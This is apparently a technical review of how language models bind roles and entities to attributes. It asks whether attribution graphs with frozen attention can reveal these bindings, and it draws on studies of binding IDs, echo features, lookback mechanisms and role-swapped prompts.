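*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar test on the query side. The prompt lists two entities with their attributes, then names one of the entities. At that last position, the experiment subtracts the average vector for "first pair", adds the average vector for "second pair", and checks whether the model gives the other entity's attribute. The averages come from half of the entities and the test uses the other half, so a success can't come from memorised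 words. If the vectors act only through the attention pattern, an attribution graph with frozen attention could not predict the result.

### Role or position?

In the worked example, the head attends to the noun after the verb when the clause is active. Two different heads fit that description. One, the position head, attends to the noun after the verb in every clause, active or passive. The other, the role head, attends to the noun after the verb in an active clause and the noun before the verb in a passive one. Both give a score of 4 to the noun they attend to, and they have the same OV circuit.

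| First sentence of the prompt | Position head attends to | Role head attends to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | man (0.982) | man (0.982) | man |
| The man bit the dog. | dog (0.982) | dog (0.982) | dog |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | dog (0.982) | man (0.982) | man |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | man (0.982) | dog (0.982) | dog |

On the two active sentences, the two heads have identical frozen graphs, because in an active English sentence the one bitten is always the noun after the verb. We therefore can't tell from these graphs which head the model has. The heads differ only on the passives, where the position head gets both answers wrong.

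The role-swapped pair is still useful because it rules out a model that answers from general knowledge about dogs and people. Ruling out a model that relies on word position requires an active-passive pair with the same roles, such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog". The four sentences in the table provide both comparisons, since each noun is the one bitten in one active sentence and one passive sentence.

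A QK circuit also handles voice easily, while a single transcoder feature does not. In their study of how models add numbers, Ameisen and colleagues derived a limit on features whose inputs simply add up, which applies here if the inputs are voice and position. Suppose a feature for "the one bitten" fires on the noun after an active verb and on the noun before a passive verb. Then it must also fire in at least one of the other two combinations, where the noun is the biter. A network can get around this with intermediate features, but that takes an extra step. An attention score avoids the limit because it multiplies the query by the key. Let the query be $+1$ for active and $-1$ for passive, and let the key be $+1$ for a noun after the verb and $-1$ for a noun before it. The product is $+1$ for the one bitten and $-1$ for the biter in all four cases. If a model does use this shortcut, a graph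 built with frozen attention won't show it.

Language models may use rules of thumb about position. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reviews work in which a Korean version of GPT-2 sorted nouns into roles well only under some conditions. It seemed to combine two heuristics, that the agent comes first and that the agent has the nominative case marker. The review also covers BERT-family models that were shown a new verb in active sentences but did not extend it to the matching passives.

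Other evidence is more favourable to the models. *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?* (2022) found that pretrained models consistently distinguished the thing given from its recipient in both active and passive sentences about giving. These results concern other models and other roles, so they don't settle whether any particular head in a current model follows position or role.

### Choosing sentences that can tell them apart

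Even a full set of active and passive sentences doesn't rule out one shortcut. Denning and colleagues point out that a classifier could compare sentences by tracking noun order and whether "by" is present. A head could similarly attend to the noun after the verb unless the sentence contains "by". It would answer all four prompts in the table correctly. The rule gives no answer for "It was the man that the dog bit", which has no "by" and no noun after the verb.

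Denning's team designed their second experiment to rule out this kind of shortcut. They wrote sentences about giving in 12 structures, including actives, passives and sentences of the "it was the milk that…" type, and used both assignments of giver and recipient in each. They trained their classifiers on ten structures at a time and tested them on the other two, so a rule that worked only for familiar structures would fail. The same design would benefit work on attribution graphs of role-swapped prompts. Researchers could form a hypothesis from the graphs of some structures and test it on the rest.

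Some existing studies of role circuits don't vary voice and role independently. Aljaafari and colleagues compare prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", where the next word names a destination, with "The courier delivered the package with the", where it names an instrument. Only the preposition changes, which isolates its effect well. But because both prompts are in the active voice, the comparison can't show whether a model keeps agent and patient apart when the voice changes. Their eight roles include beneficiary, location and time, but not agent or patient.

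*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) has the opposite restriction, tracing circuits on the beginnings of passive sentences, where the verb makes either a living agent or an inanimate cause more likely to follow. The paper warns that its results do not establish that the same computation assigns roles in active sentences.

Both studies also discard prompts on which the model fails. This is sensible for finding the circuit behind a successful behaviour, because a model that fails may not have the circuit. It would be a mistake in a test of role against position. The position head differs from the role head by answering "dog" after "The man was bitten by the dog", and a filter for correct answers would remove that prompt. The graphs of the remaining active sentences would fit both heads.

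The contrast prompts that Lee and colleagues wrote for Llama show how to separate two cues that usually occur together. To isolate order, they shuffled the same objects across prompts and always asked about the same one, so that only its place in the list varied. To isolate identity, they replaced only the object in question, for example "jam" with "pen", and kept its place in the list. A role-binding experiment can separate voice from noun order in the same way.

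Adding sentences helps distinguish the position head from the role head because the two heads disagree about some of them, and a single passive sentence is enough. Adding sentences can't distinguish two explanations by behaviour if they agree on every input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examines small networks trained on toy tasks, where every candidate explanation can be enumerated. It reports that several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

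In the worked example, however, the model's answer to the passive sentence is enough to tell the two heads apart, because their graphs differ on exactly the prompts where the answers differ. Even on the passive, the role head's frozen graph has an edge of 9.82 from "man" to "man" and zero for voice, so a reader has to compare prompts to infer that voice matters.

### Where the argument stops holding

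The argument assumes that the model finds the answer by an attention lookup when it reaches the question, and that the OV circuit copies no information about roles. Either assumption could be false for a real model.

A model could work out the roles as it reads the first sentence and encode them in features, such as one for "man, as the one bitten". The graph could still show an edge from such a feature to the answer when attention is frozen.

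The OV circuit might also copy the position feature along with the noun. If it passes on 3 units of "noun after the verb" to some later feature, the edge is $1 \times 0.982 \times 3 = 2.95$, and the position feature appears in the graph. This edge measures the feature's effect after the head has moved it, though a reader could easily mistake it for the reason the head chose that noun. That reason is the feature's effect on the attention score, which still has no edge. If the role head also moves information about voice, the two heads' graphs would differ even on active sentences, and the underdetermination would be weaker.

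Real heads also use more than one cue. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the last token of a prompt contains three kinds of signal for retrieving a bound entity, and position is only one of them. Exchanging the position features might so move only part of the attention, as it did with order in Llama. The frozen graph's error would then be smaller, and the model might not change its answer.

The worked example also has just one head, whereas real models tend to spread a lookup over many. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to change where it attended when completing a name. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze attention in the others. Their method,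 QK attribution, splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, so it could in principle list "noun after the verb" among the causes of the score of 4. But exchanging the position features in a single head of a real model may leave the answer at "man", even if those features determine where that head attends.

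## Can the features in a graph carry the roles themselves?

A graph with frozen attention could include a feature such as "man, as the one bitten" if the model encodes the roles in its activations as it processes the sentence.

### Two heads with different matrices

Suppose two heads at the full stop after "The dog bit the man." read the sentence. One attends to the noun before the verb, the other to the noun after it, and each has its own OV circuit. Call the two OV matrices $A$ and $B$. If $x$ is the vector of the first noun and $y$ that of the second, the heads together write

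$$r = Ax + By$$

For a small example, let "dog" be $(1, 0)$ and "man" be $(0, 1)$. Let $A$ copy a noun into the first two of four numbers, and $B$ into the last two. Then

$$r_{\text{dog bit man}} = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad r_{\text{man bit dog}} = (0, 1, 1, 0)$$

whereas the plain sum of the nouns is $(1, 1)$ for both. In general, swapping the nouns changes $r$ by

$$(Ax + By) - (Ay + Bx) = (A - B)(x - y)$$

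so $r$ distinguishes the two sentences unless both matrices treat the difference between the nouns in the same way.

A CLT feature can read this code. A feature for "man, as the one bitten" needs the encoder vector $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ and a threshold of, say, 0.5. Its input is 1 after "The dog bit the man" and 0 after "The man bit the dog". A feature for "dog, as the one bitten" has the encoder vector $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and is active only after the second sentence. The two graphs therefore have different nodes at the full stop. If the second head puts 0.98 of its attention on "man", the edge from "man" to "man, as the one bitten" is $1 \times 0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$.

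Features of this kind can also show how the model answers a question. Suppose the prompt then asks who was bitten, and a later head copies everything from the full stop to the last position. Attention can only choose between positions, and the full stop now carries information about both nouns, so an MLP may have to choose between them. A CLT feature that promotes the answer "man" could receive 1 from "asks for the one bitten" and 1 from "man, as the one bitten", with a threshold of 1.5. The graph would show both edges. If a researcher swapped the role features at the full stop, the local replacement model would correctly change its answer to "dog", because no attention pattern has to change.

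This is the best case for attribution graphs, but the 0.98 still enters the edge as a constant, so the graph doesn't explain why the second head attended to "man". The feature's name could also be wrong. If the second head is a position head, the feature means "man, after the verb".

Wattenberg and Viégas think it plausible that transformers use something like $Ax + By$, but they list three ways in which attention differs from the textbook version. The model applies nonlinear steps between layers. Each head's matrix has low rank, so it can write to only a small part of the residual stream. Finally, two heads' matrices may not differ much.

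Ameisen and colleagues' published graph for the acronym example has features that resemble these, such as "say _A", which promotes an A after one other letter. An edge runs from "Analytics" to this feature through the OV circuits of attention heads, and the later features "say DA_" and "say DAG" build on it. When the researchers suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", "say DA_" became weaker. These features link a letter to its place in the acronym, so exchanging the two words should activate different ones. Agents and patients could work differently, though, because the example only shows letters linked to positions in the output.

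### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas worked out what a dictionary method should find in a code like this. They start with $m$ feature vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ that point in random directions, and let $x$ and $y$ each contain any given feature with probability $1/m$. On average, then, $x$ and $y$ have one feature each. They consider the simpler code

$$z = x + Ay$$

with a random matrix $A$. Multiplying $v_i$ by $A$ gives a new vector, $Av_i$, which is probably almost at right angles to all the original ones. So $z$ is a sparse sum of vectors from a list twice as long as the original:

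$$\{v_1, \ldots, v_m, Av_1, \ldots, Av_m\}$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that sees enough examples of $z$ should recover all $2m$ features, two for each concept, with $v_i$ for the first place in the pair and $Av_i$ for the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo features". A code for lists of three would produce three features per concept.

Wattenberg and Viégas present echo features as a problem, because a catalogue that lists the same concept several times is hard to use. For role binding, the duplicates are useful, since $v_{\text{man}}$ means "man, in the first role" and $Av_{\text{man}}$ means "man, in the second role". But both features are active on text about men, so a researcher could easily label both "man" and merge them into one supernode. The two role-swapped sentences would then have the same boxes again. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear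 transformation that maps many features onto their duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for echo features and would also show which features belong to which role.

Echo features can also mislead researchers who try to control a model. In another of Wattenberg and Viégas's examples, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t_i' = t_i + At_{i-1}$$

Let $v$ be a feature for toxic content in the current word, and $Av$ the corresponding feature for the previous word. A probe trained on many positions might learn $v + Av$, and one trained only on the last token of each prompt might learn $Av$. Both could predict toxicity well. But the current word may affect what the model writes next more than the previous word does, so the best direction for reducing toxicity would be $c_1 v + c_2 Av$ with different weights, which neither probe provides. Similarly,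 a direction that combines both "man" features could detect that a text mentions a man, but suppressing it would remove him from both roles.

### Have researchers found role features in real models?

The closest test so far comes from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They propose that models represent a sentence as a tensor product representation, an idea that Paul Smolensky developed in 1990. Each role has a vector $r$, each word that fills a role has a vector $f$, and the code for the sentence is the sum of the products $f \otimes r$, multiplied by a matrix $W$. For any one role, $r$ and $W$ are fixed, so together they act on $f$ as a single matrix. A sentence with a subject, a verb and an object therefore has the code

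$$A f_{\text{subject}} + C f_{\text{verb}} + B f_{\text{object}} + b$$

which is $Ax + By$ with a term for the verb and a constant.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), it explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the activations at the full stop. They then trained SAEs on the same activations and scored the features against concepts such as "subject-actor" by the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Ordinary SAEs scored 94 to 98 percent in the three language models. SAEs with features taken directly from the fitted formula, one for each pairing of word and role, scored 95 to 99.9 percent.

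This is good evidence that a dictionary can have separate features for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object. But every sentence in that experiment was in the active voice and followed the same template, so "subject" always meant the first noun. The SAEs were also trained only on these sentences, where roles and occupations are almost all that varies. A dictionary trained on ordinary text has to represent everything else too.

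Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the models use this code. A typical prompt was "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". In ordinary activation patching, researchers replace an activation with the corresponding one from a second prompt, here one whose subject is "linguist", and measure how far the answer moves towards "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead used their formula to calculate the change to the activation. The effects closely matched those of ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models. The formula therefore captures what the later layers use to name the subject, even when the sentence to complete is passive. The experiment put a new person in the role and did not exchange the two people already in the sentence.

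*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) looked for role features in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the recipient, "Mary". Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 activations at the last token. All 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active (30 to 52 on average) when the name was the recipient and weakly active (0 to 7) when it was the giver.

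Two simpler explanations could account for these features, which look like they represent "Mary, as the recipient". At the last token the model is about to say the recipient's name, so the feature could mean "say Mary". And in these prompts the giver's name always appears twice and the recipient's once, so a model could solve the task by counting. The features also mattered less than their selectivity suggests. GPT-2 still answered 98 percent of the prompts correctly with the 15 most selective ones removed together. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features stayed active, but removing one reduced the model's preference for the right name by less than half as much as it had with the original wording.

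Grammatical information may also be spread over several features. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) recovered a word's part of speech from SAE features, but found that compact groups of features, rather than single ones, carry each category. If roles work the same way, a graph could contain the role of "man" without any node that a researcher would label with it.

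### Dark matter

Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that is present in a model but missing from its list of readable features. They describe two ways binding could produce it.

One way is a code that multiplies the two participants instead of adding them. If $x$ and $y$ are sums of features with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, and $\pi$ is a projection that squeezes the product into a vector of ordinary size, then

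$$r = \pi(xy^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

Every pair of concepts now has its own vector, so $m$ features become $m^2$. For 1,000 nouns, an additive code needs 2,000 features, one for each noun in each role, and the product code needs a million. Most pairs are rare, so a dictionary might get enough examples of dogs and men together to learn a feature for that pair, but not enough of capybaras and ducks. Zhang and McCoy's code also uses a product, but of a word and a role, and there are few enough roles that the number of features stays manageable.

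The other way is for the model to mark things that belong together with matching tags, known as binding IDs. A tag only has to resemble its partner and differ from the other tags in the same text, so it could point in a new direction in each text. Dictionary methods look for directions that recur across many texts, so they might miss these tags. Features that do recur could still be hard to label. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes "context-binding" features, which stand for different concepts in different texts, so no fixed label fits them.

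A model could also encode order in how strongly features are active. *Order by Scale* finds this in a small attention-only transformer, which represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum of the two items. With made-up weights, and with $x$ for "dog" and $y$ for "man", "dog, man" could be $2x + y$ and "man, dog" $x + 2y$. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this model. One feature's activation correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling that feature made the model swap its two outputs in 77.8 percent of the cases where the feature was active. If language models did the same, the graphs of two role-swapped sentences could have the same nodes and differ only in the numbers on nodes and edges, which simplified diagrams usually leave out.

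In large models, the closest thing to dark matter is Dawlah and colleagues' finding that the word-indexed workspace contains almost no role information. When they removed the workspace from the activations and trained a probe on what was left, it still predicted roles with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. But the workspace did matter in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where deleting its ten most active directions at the noun's position reduced accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 percent. Deleting ten random directions caused almost no binding-specific damage. The other two models showed no binding-specific damage.

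### A small model whose bindings are fully known

A researcher who finds no role feature in a large model can't tell whether the dictionary missed it or the model never had it. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, avoids this problem by using a model small enough to reverse-engineer completely. A member of the team gives more details in *Investigating Relational Composition*.

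The model is a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer, and no MLPs. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, such as "Alice lives-in Paris", with a comma after each. It then gives a relation and a first entity, and the model has to return the second entity. The query reverses the order of the first two items so that the model can't continue a repeated sequence. After 16 million training examples, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

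At each comma, one head in the first layer writes the "address" of the fact, meaning its first entity and relation, and the other head writes the "payload", the second entity. A linear probe could read both with 100 percent accuracy. The team averaged the address vectors for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation and compared them with a simple sum:

$$\text{address}(E_1, R) \approx \mu + u_{E_1} + v_R$$

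Here $\mu$ is a shared average, $u_{E_1}$ depends only on the entity, and $v_R$ depends only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8 percent of the variance. In the second layer, the query matches the address at the correct comma, and the heads copy the payload from there. Both heads attended most strongly to that comma in every test prompt.

To test whether the address controls the answer, the team copied the address of the correct fact to the comma of a wrong one, which made the model's output waver between the two answers. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the wrong fact's payload, and the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's went from −24.46 to +24.49.

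The team then trained SAEs with 1,024 features, about eight of them active at a time, and looked for the single feature that best identified each item. They scored each feature with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the feature is active on nearly all examples of the item and on little else.

| What the feature should identify | Where the SAE read | Probe accuracy | Best single feature (mean F1) |
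|---|---|---|---|
| First entity | output of the address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation | output of the address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| First entity and relation together | residual stream after layer 1 | 100% | 0.195 |
| Second entity (payload) | residual stream after layer 1 | 100% | 0.958 |

The score of 0.195 is not strong evidence of dark matter, because a good dictionary would also score low here. Each address is a sum, so the natural features are one per entity and one per relation. Suppose the 1,000 addresses come from 100 entities and ten relations. A perfect "Alice" feature is active on all of Alice's addresses, and only a tenth of those are "Alice, lives-in", so its F1 for that address is about 0.18. The dictionary also had too few features to give each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 payloads its own.

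The scores for the separate parts are more worrying, at 0.585 and 0.778. A dictionary that had found the sum's real components should have scored close to 1 on both. The SAE still reconstructed 99.9 percent of the variance, so the information survived but was spread over several features. *Investigating Relational Composition* says this is "not a full dark-matter result", which seems right.

### From sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

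These results don't transfer directly to attribution graphs. CLTs replace only a model's MLPs, and the small model has none. Its attribution graph would have no features, just edges from the prompt tokens to the answer. The payload "Paris" would have a large edge and the address would have almost none, as with the noun and its position feature in the worked example. Even a perfect dictionary of address features wouldn't change this.

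In a language model with MLPs, a CLT feature can read an additive role code from the residual stream as easily as an SAE feature can. But an SAE is trained to reproduce the whole activation, including information that only later attention heads use, while a CLT is trained to reproduce only what the MLPs write. The CLT therefore needs a feature for "man, as the one bitten" only if some MLP uses that combination. If one attention head writes the roles and another uses them in its query or key, the CLT can leave the roles out without any loss in accuracy, and they will not appear even in the error nodes.

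The low F1 scores therefore can't predict how well CLTs would do. CLTs could do better where an MLP combines a noun with its role, because a feature with a high enough threshold can be active only when both are present. The sparsity penalty also favours such a feature, since one combined feature incurs about half the penalty of two separate ones. CLTs would do worse wherever one attention head passes the binding to another.

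Zhang and McCoy, Munigety and the small-model study all used SAEs, so none of them tested transcoder features. Such a test needs no new method. Researchers could take a model that already has a CLT, run it on the four active and passive sentences about the dog and the man, and look for a feature at the full stop that fires only in the two where the man is bitten. Repeating the test with other nouns and sentence structures would show whether the feature follows the role or only the wording.

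## Where do language models keep bindings?

Freezing attention patterns removes little binding information from an attribution graph if the model stores role bindings in its residual stream, where later MLPs read them, but removes a lot if the bindings only affect where attention heads attend. Researchers have studied both mechanisms, and several found that a single computation uses both.

### Roles in whole sentences

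Denning and colleagues looked for agents and patients in four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), and Persimmon (8 billion). They compared the activations for 94 base sentences with those for the passive and swapped versions, using cosine similarity across all the hidden units, the individual numbers in a layer's activations.

In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where 77 to 91 percent of sentences showed it (95 percent confidence interval). The 120 people who rated the same kinds of pairs rated the passive closer. They rated the swapped sentence no closer to the original than a sentence that reversed the roles and also changed the grammar and the words.

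Overall similarity mostly reflects whatever varies most across the units, so a few units that track roles would barely affect it. In the second experiment, on sentences about giving, the team looked for such units by training classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. Classifiers that took the hidden units as input were mostly less than 60 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, had a confidence interval of 59 to 67 percent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which structures the team held out.

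Attention heads did better. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the team trained the same kind of classifier on ten attention weights between the verb, the giver, the recipient and the thing given. Several heads scored well, and the best, head 5 in layer 11, reached 79 percent accuracy (confidence interval 78.4 to 80.1 percent). Its accuracy varied little with grammar, from 80.1 percent for sentences that matched on the three grammatical features the team varied to 78.4 percent for sentences that differed on all three. In this head, the verb and the thing given both attended more to the giver than to the recipient across most structures.

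Among the human participants, 70.3 percent rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with opposite roles. That figure is only loosely comparable to the head's 79 percent, because the participants rated similarity and were not asked about roles.

Denning's team could test heads only in BERT, which lets every word attend to every other word. In a left-to-right model, some of the ten weights would not exist. So the result does not show whether GPT-2 or Llama 2 has similar heads.

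Despite this result, the hidden states that enter a head's layer must together contain role information, because BERT computes the head's weights from them. Extracting that information may require a query from one word and a key from another, so a classifier that reads one position could miss it. Other researchers did find roles at a single position, the end of the sentence, but Dawlah and colleagues' probes failed on new nouns, and Zhang and McCoy's sentences all followed one template. These results suggest that the residual stream holds the roles in a form that depends on the wording, and that at least some heads in BERT compute something more general.

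An attribution graph that froze head 5's attention weights would show information about the giver reaching the verb, but it would miss the role binding itself, the reason the head attended to the giver rather than the recipient.

Aljaafari and colleagues traced circuits for other roles in three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, and in a Llama model with a billion parameters. In the largest Pythia, the top 20 nodes carried about 90 percent of the attribution for each of the four roles they report in most detail: beneficiary, instrument, location and time. The circuits for different roles shared few components. This is evidence that small sets of components handle each role, though the study leaves out agent and patient. A head can matter because of where it attends or because of what it copies, and scores for whole heads don't separate the two. But the beneficiary circuit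 includes many steps in which one head's output feeds into what a later head copies, and freezing attention preserves that kind of combination.

### Tags on entities and attributes

Most of the detailed evidence on binding comes from prompts that pair people with places or boxes with objects. These pairings differ from agent and patient roles, but researchers can swap them inside the model and see the answer change.

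Feng and Steinhardt proposed the first widely used account, in which the model attaches the same abstract tag, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. Their main prompts place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. The model gives "Alice" and "France" one tag and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

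They hypothesised that the tag is a vector that the model adds to the representation of the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the entity and attribute halves of tag $k$. If this is right, averaging the difference between the second and first attributes' representations over many prompts cancels the particular countries and leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding that difference to the first country's representation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags.

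Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 samples and tried the exchange in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In the accuracies below, an answer is correct if it matches the original pairing.

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
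| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Exchanging the tags on one side reverses the answers, and exchanging them on both sides restores the original answers. The model's answers therefore depend on whether the two tags match, not on the absolute value of either tag.

Tags also carried over between tasks. On the capitals task with three people per prompt, where guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, the task's own tags gave 88 percent and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. Tags from a task with longer biographies gave only 47 percent, and in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

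Binding IDs are in the residual stream, so a dictionary could in principle include a feature for "second pair". Wattenberg and Viégas worried that such IDs might point in a new direction in every text, which would prevent dictionary methods from finding them. That worry seems too strong for these tasks, because a difference averaged over many prompts could not have worked if each prompt had used new directions. Some IDs are also more distinct than others. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two IDs close together, accuracy fell towards 50 percent, as if the model could no longer distinguish the pairs. They speculated that attention heads compare the IDs, because an attention score is a product of two vectors and could measure how close they are, but they did not test this.

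A single tag per pair isn't enough when an entity has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They gave each place two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, so that Berlin is (2, 2). They fitted a linear map from the activations at the place names in layer 15 to these two numbers. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five dimensions were enough for a near-perfect fit. The activations formed a grid when plotted along the two strongest directions, with one cell for each combination of person and relation. The small attention-only model with additive addresses learned a similar code, an entity part plus a relation part.

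To check that the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean now lives in Perm, so the answer is Berlin, where Jose now lives. When they shifted the example place along the relation direction to the next relation, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the place under the next relation rose. Shifting the person index, or either index at the last token, also had the intended effect. Large disturbances within the subspace made the model fail, while disturbances in a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

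The relation index might apply to agents and patients, since the biter and the bitten have different relations to the same event. Nobody has tested this with the cell method, but one of the team's controls is relevant to whether the index reflects role or position. They listed four jobs for a person and varied which ones the person enjoyed and which ones the person hated. Jobs with similar relations to the person ended up close together in the subspace, so the index reflects meaning as well as order.

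The subspace is not universal. A map fitted on one topic predicted the indices on another less well until the team added the average shift between the topics. A transcoder might therefore need separate features for "second person" in texts about cities and in texts about jobs. Dai and colleagues also did not establish which components write the indices or how the model gets from a matching cell to the answer.

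### How the answer finds its binding

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed this step from start to finish in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. In one story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the answer to a question about Carla is "coffee".

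In the mechanism they found, the lookback, the model makes two copies of one piece of information early in the text. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the content to be retrieved, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to the later token where the payload will be used. An attention head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. Because the two match, the head attends to the token holding the payload, and its OV circuit moves the payload to the later token.

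Answering the question takes two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the characters and containers carry order tags such as "first character" and "second character".
2. Copies of those tags reach the drinks, where they show up in layers 33 to 38. "Coffee" now carries the tags of Carla and her container, along with its own tag, "second drink".
3. Copies of the tags for the character and container in the question reach the last token by layer 34. They match the tags at "coffee", and attention brings back "second drink".
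4. From layer 34 to 52, the last token holds "second drink" but not yet "coffee". Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" serves as the pointer for another lookup, which fetches "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested the last step with a second story that put Carla first and used new drinks, so that the answer was "tea". They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activation contained "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

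Prakash and colleagues let the attention patterns change in their experiment. With the patterns frozen, the result should differ, because the heads in layers 52 to 56 would keep their original attention weights. They would still attend to "coffee" and return it, whatever pointer the last token held. Running the experiment both ways would measure how much of the binding passes through attention patterns.

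Their tests of the first lookup show the same sign of matching as binding IDs do. Swapping the order tags at the characters and containers had no effect on its own, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When the team also held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

A third kind of lookback comes closer to tracking who did what to whom. Some stories add that Bob can see what Carla does but Carla can't see what Bob does, so the relation has a direction. The model appears to write a tag at this sentence and look it up later, between layers 24 and 31, to work out what the observer knows. The experiments changed whether one character could see the other but did not swap the observer and the observed. They therefore show that the model uses the relation, but they don't test whether it keeps the two roles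 apart.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms for retrieving a bound entity, only one of which relies on order. Take the sentence "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?" A positional mechanism retrieves the person in the second pair, and a lexical mechanism retrieves the person paired with "pie". A reflexive mechanism retrieves "Ann" directly, using a pointer left by an earlier step that already worked out the answer. The reflexive mechanism helps when the answer comes before the queried word in the text, as "Ann" comes before "pie" here.

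Across nine models and ten tasks, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism worked well for the first and last pairs in a list but became imprecise in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. In all three mechanisms, the last token's residual stream holds a pointer that selects which token to retrieve.

Training can change which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to look up items in lists of up to eight coloured shapes. The model learned to do this perfectly, relying almost entirely on position, but got only 37.2 percent right on longer lists. After further training on pictures of the shapes, where order is unreliable, it relied mainly on content, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent. A model can thus answer every ordinary prompt correctly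 with a positional shortcut, as the position head in the worked example does on active sentences.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that attention patterns can carry a binding. In its prompts, box R holds a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the contents of R and S, and a question asks what R contains. A model could rewrite all its bindings at the swap, or leave them unchanged and redirect the lookup when the question comes.

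The second description fits better. Information about the sock went directly from the sock's first mention to the answer, and changing the activations at the last token had a stronger effect than changing them at the end of the swap instruction. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89 percent of the answers right, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads.

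Oh and Demberg then transferred only attention patterns between prompts. They ran a second prompt in which the correct item was first on the list, recorded where one group of heads attended, and imposed those patterns on the original prompt, in which the first item was the rabbit. The logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had different objects in the same arrangement, and imposing its patterns raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. The patterns, which an attribution graph treats as constants, carried the location of the answer but not its content.

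To find out what determines the attention patterns, they estimated the direction of each binding ID in the heads' queries and keys, then shifted the queries, the keys or both from the correct item's ID to another item's. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention on the other item to attention on the correct one. Positive numbers mean that attention moved toward the other item.

| Model | Shift the query | Shift the keys | Shift both | Random direction |
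|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
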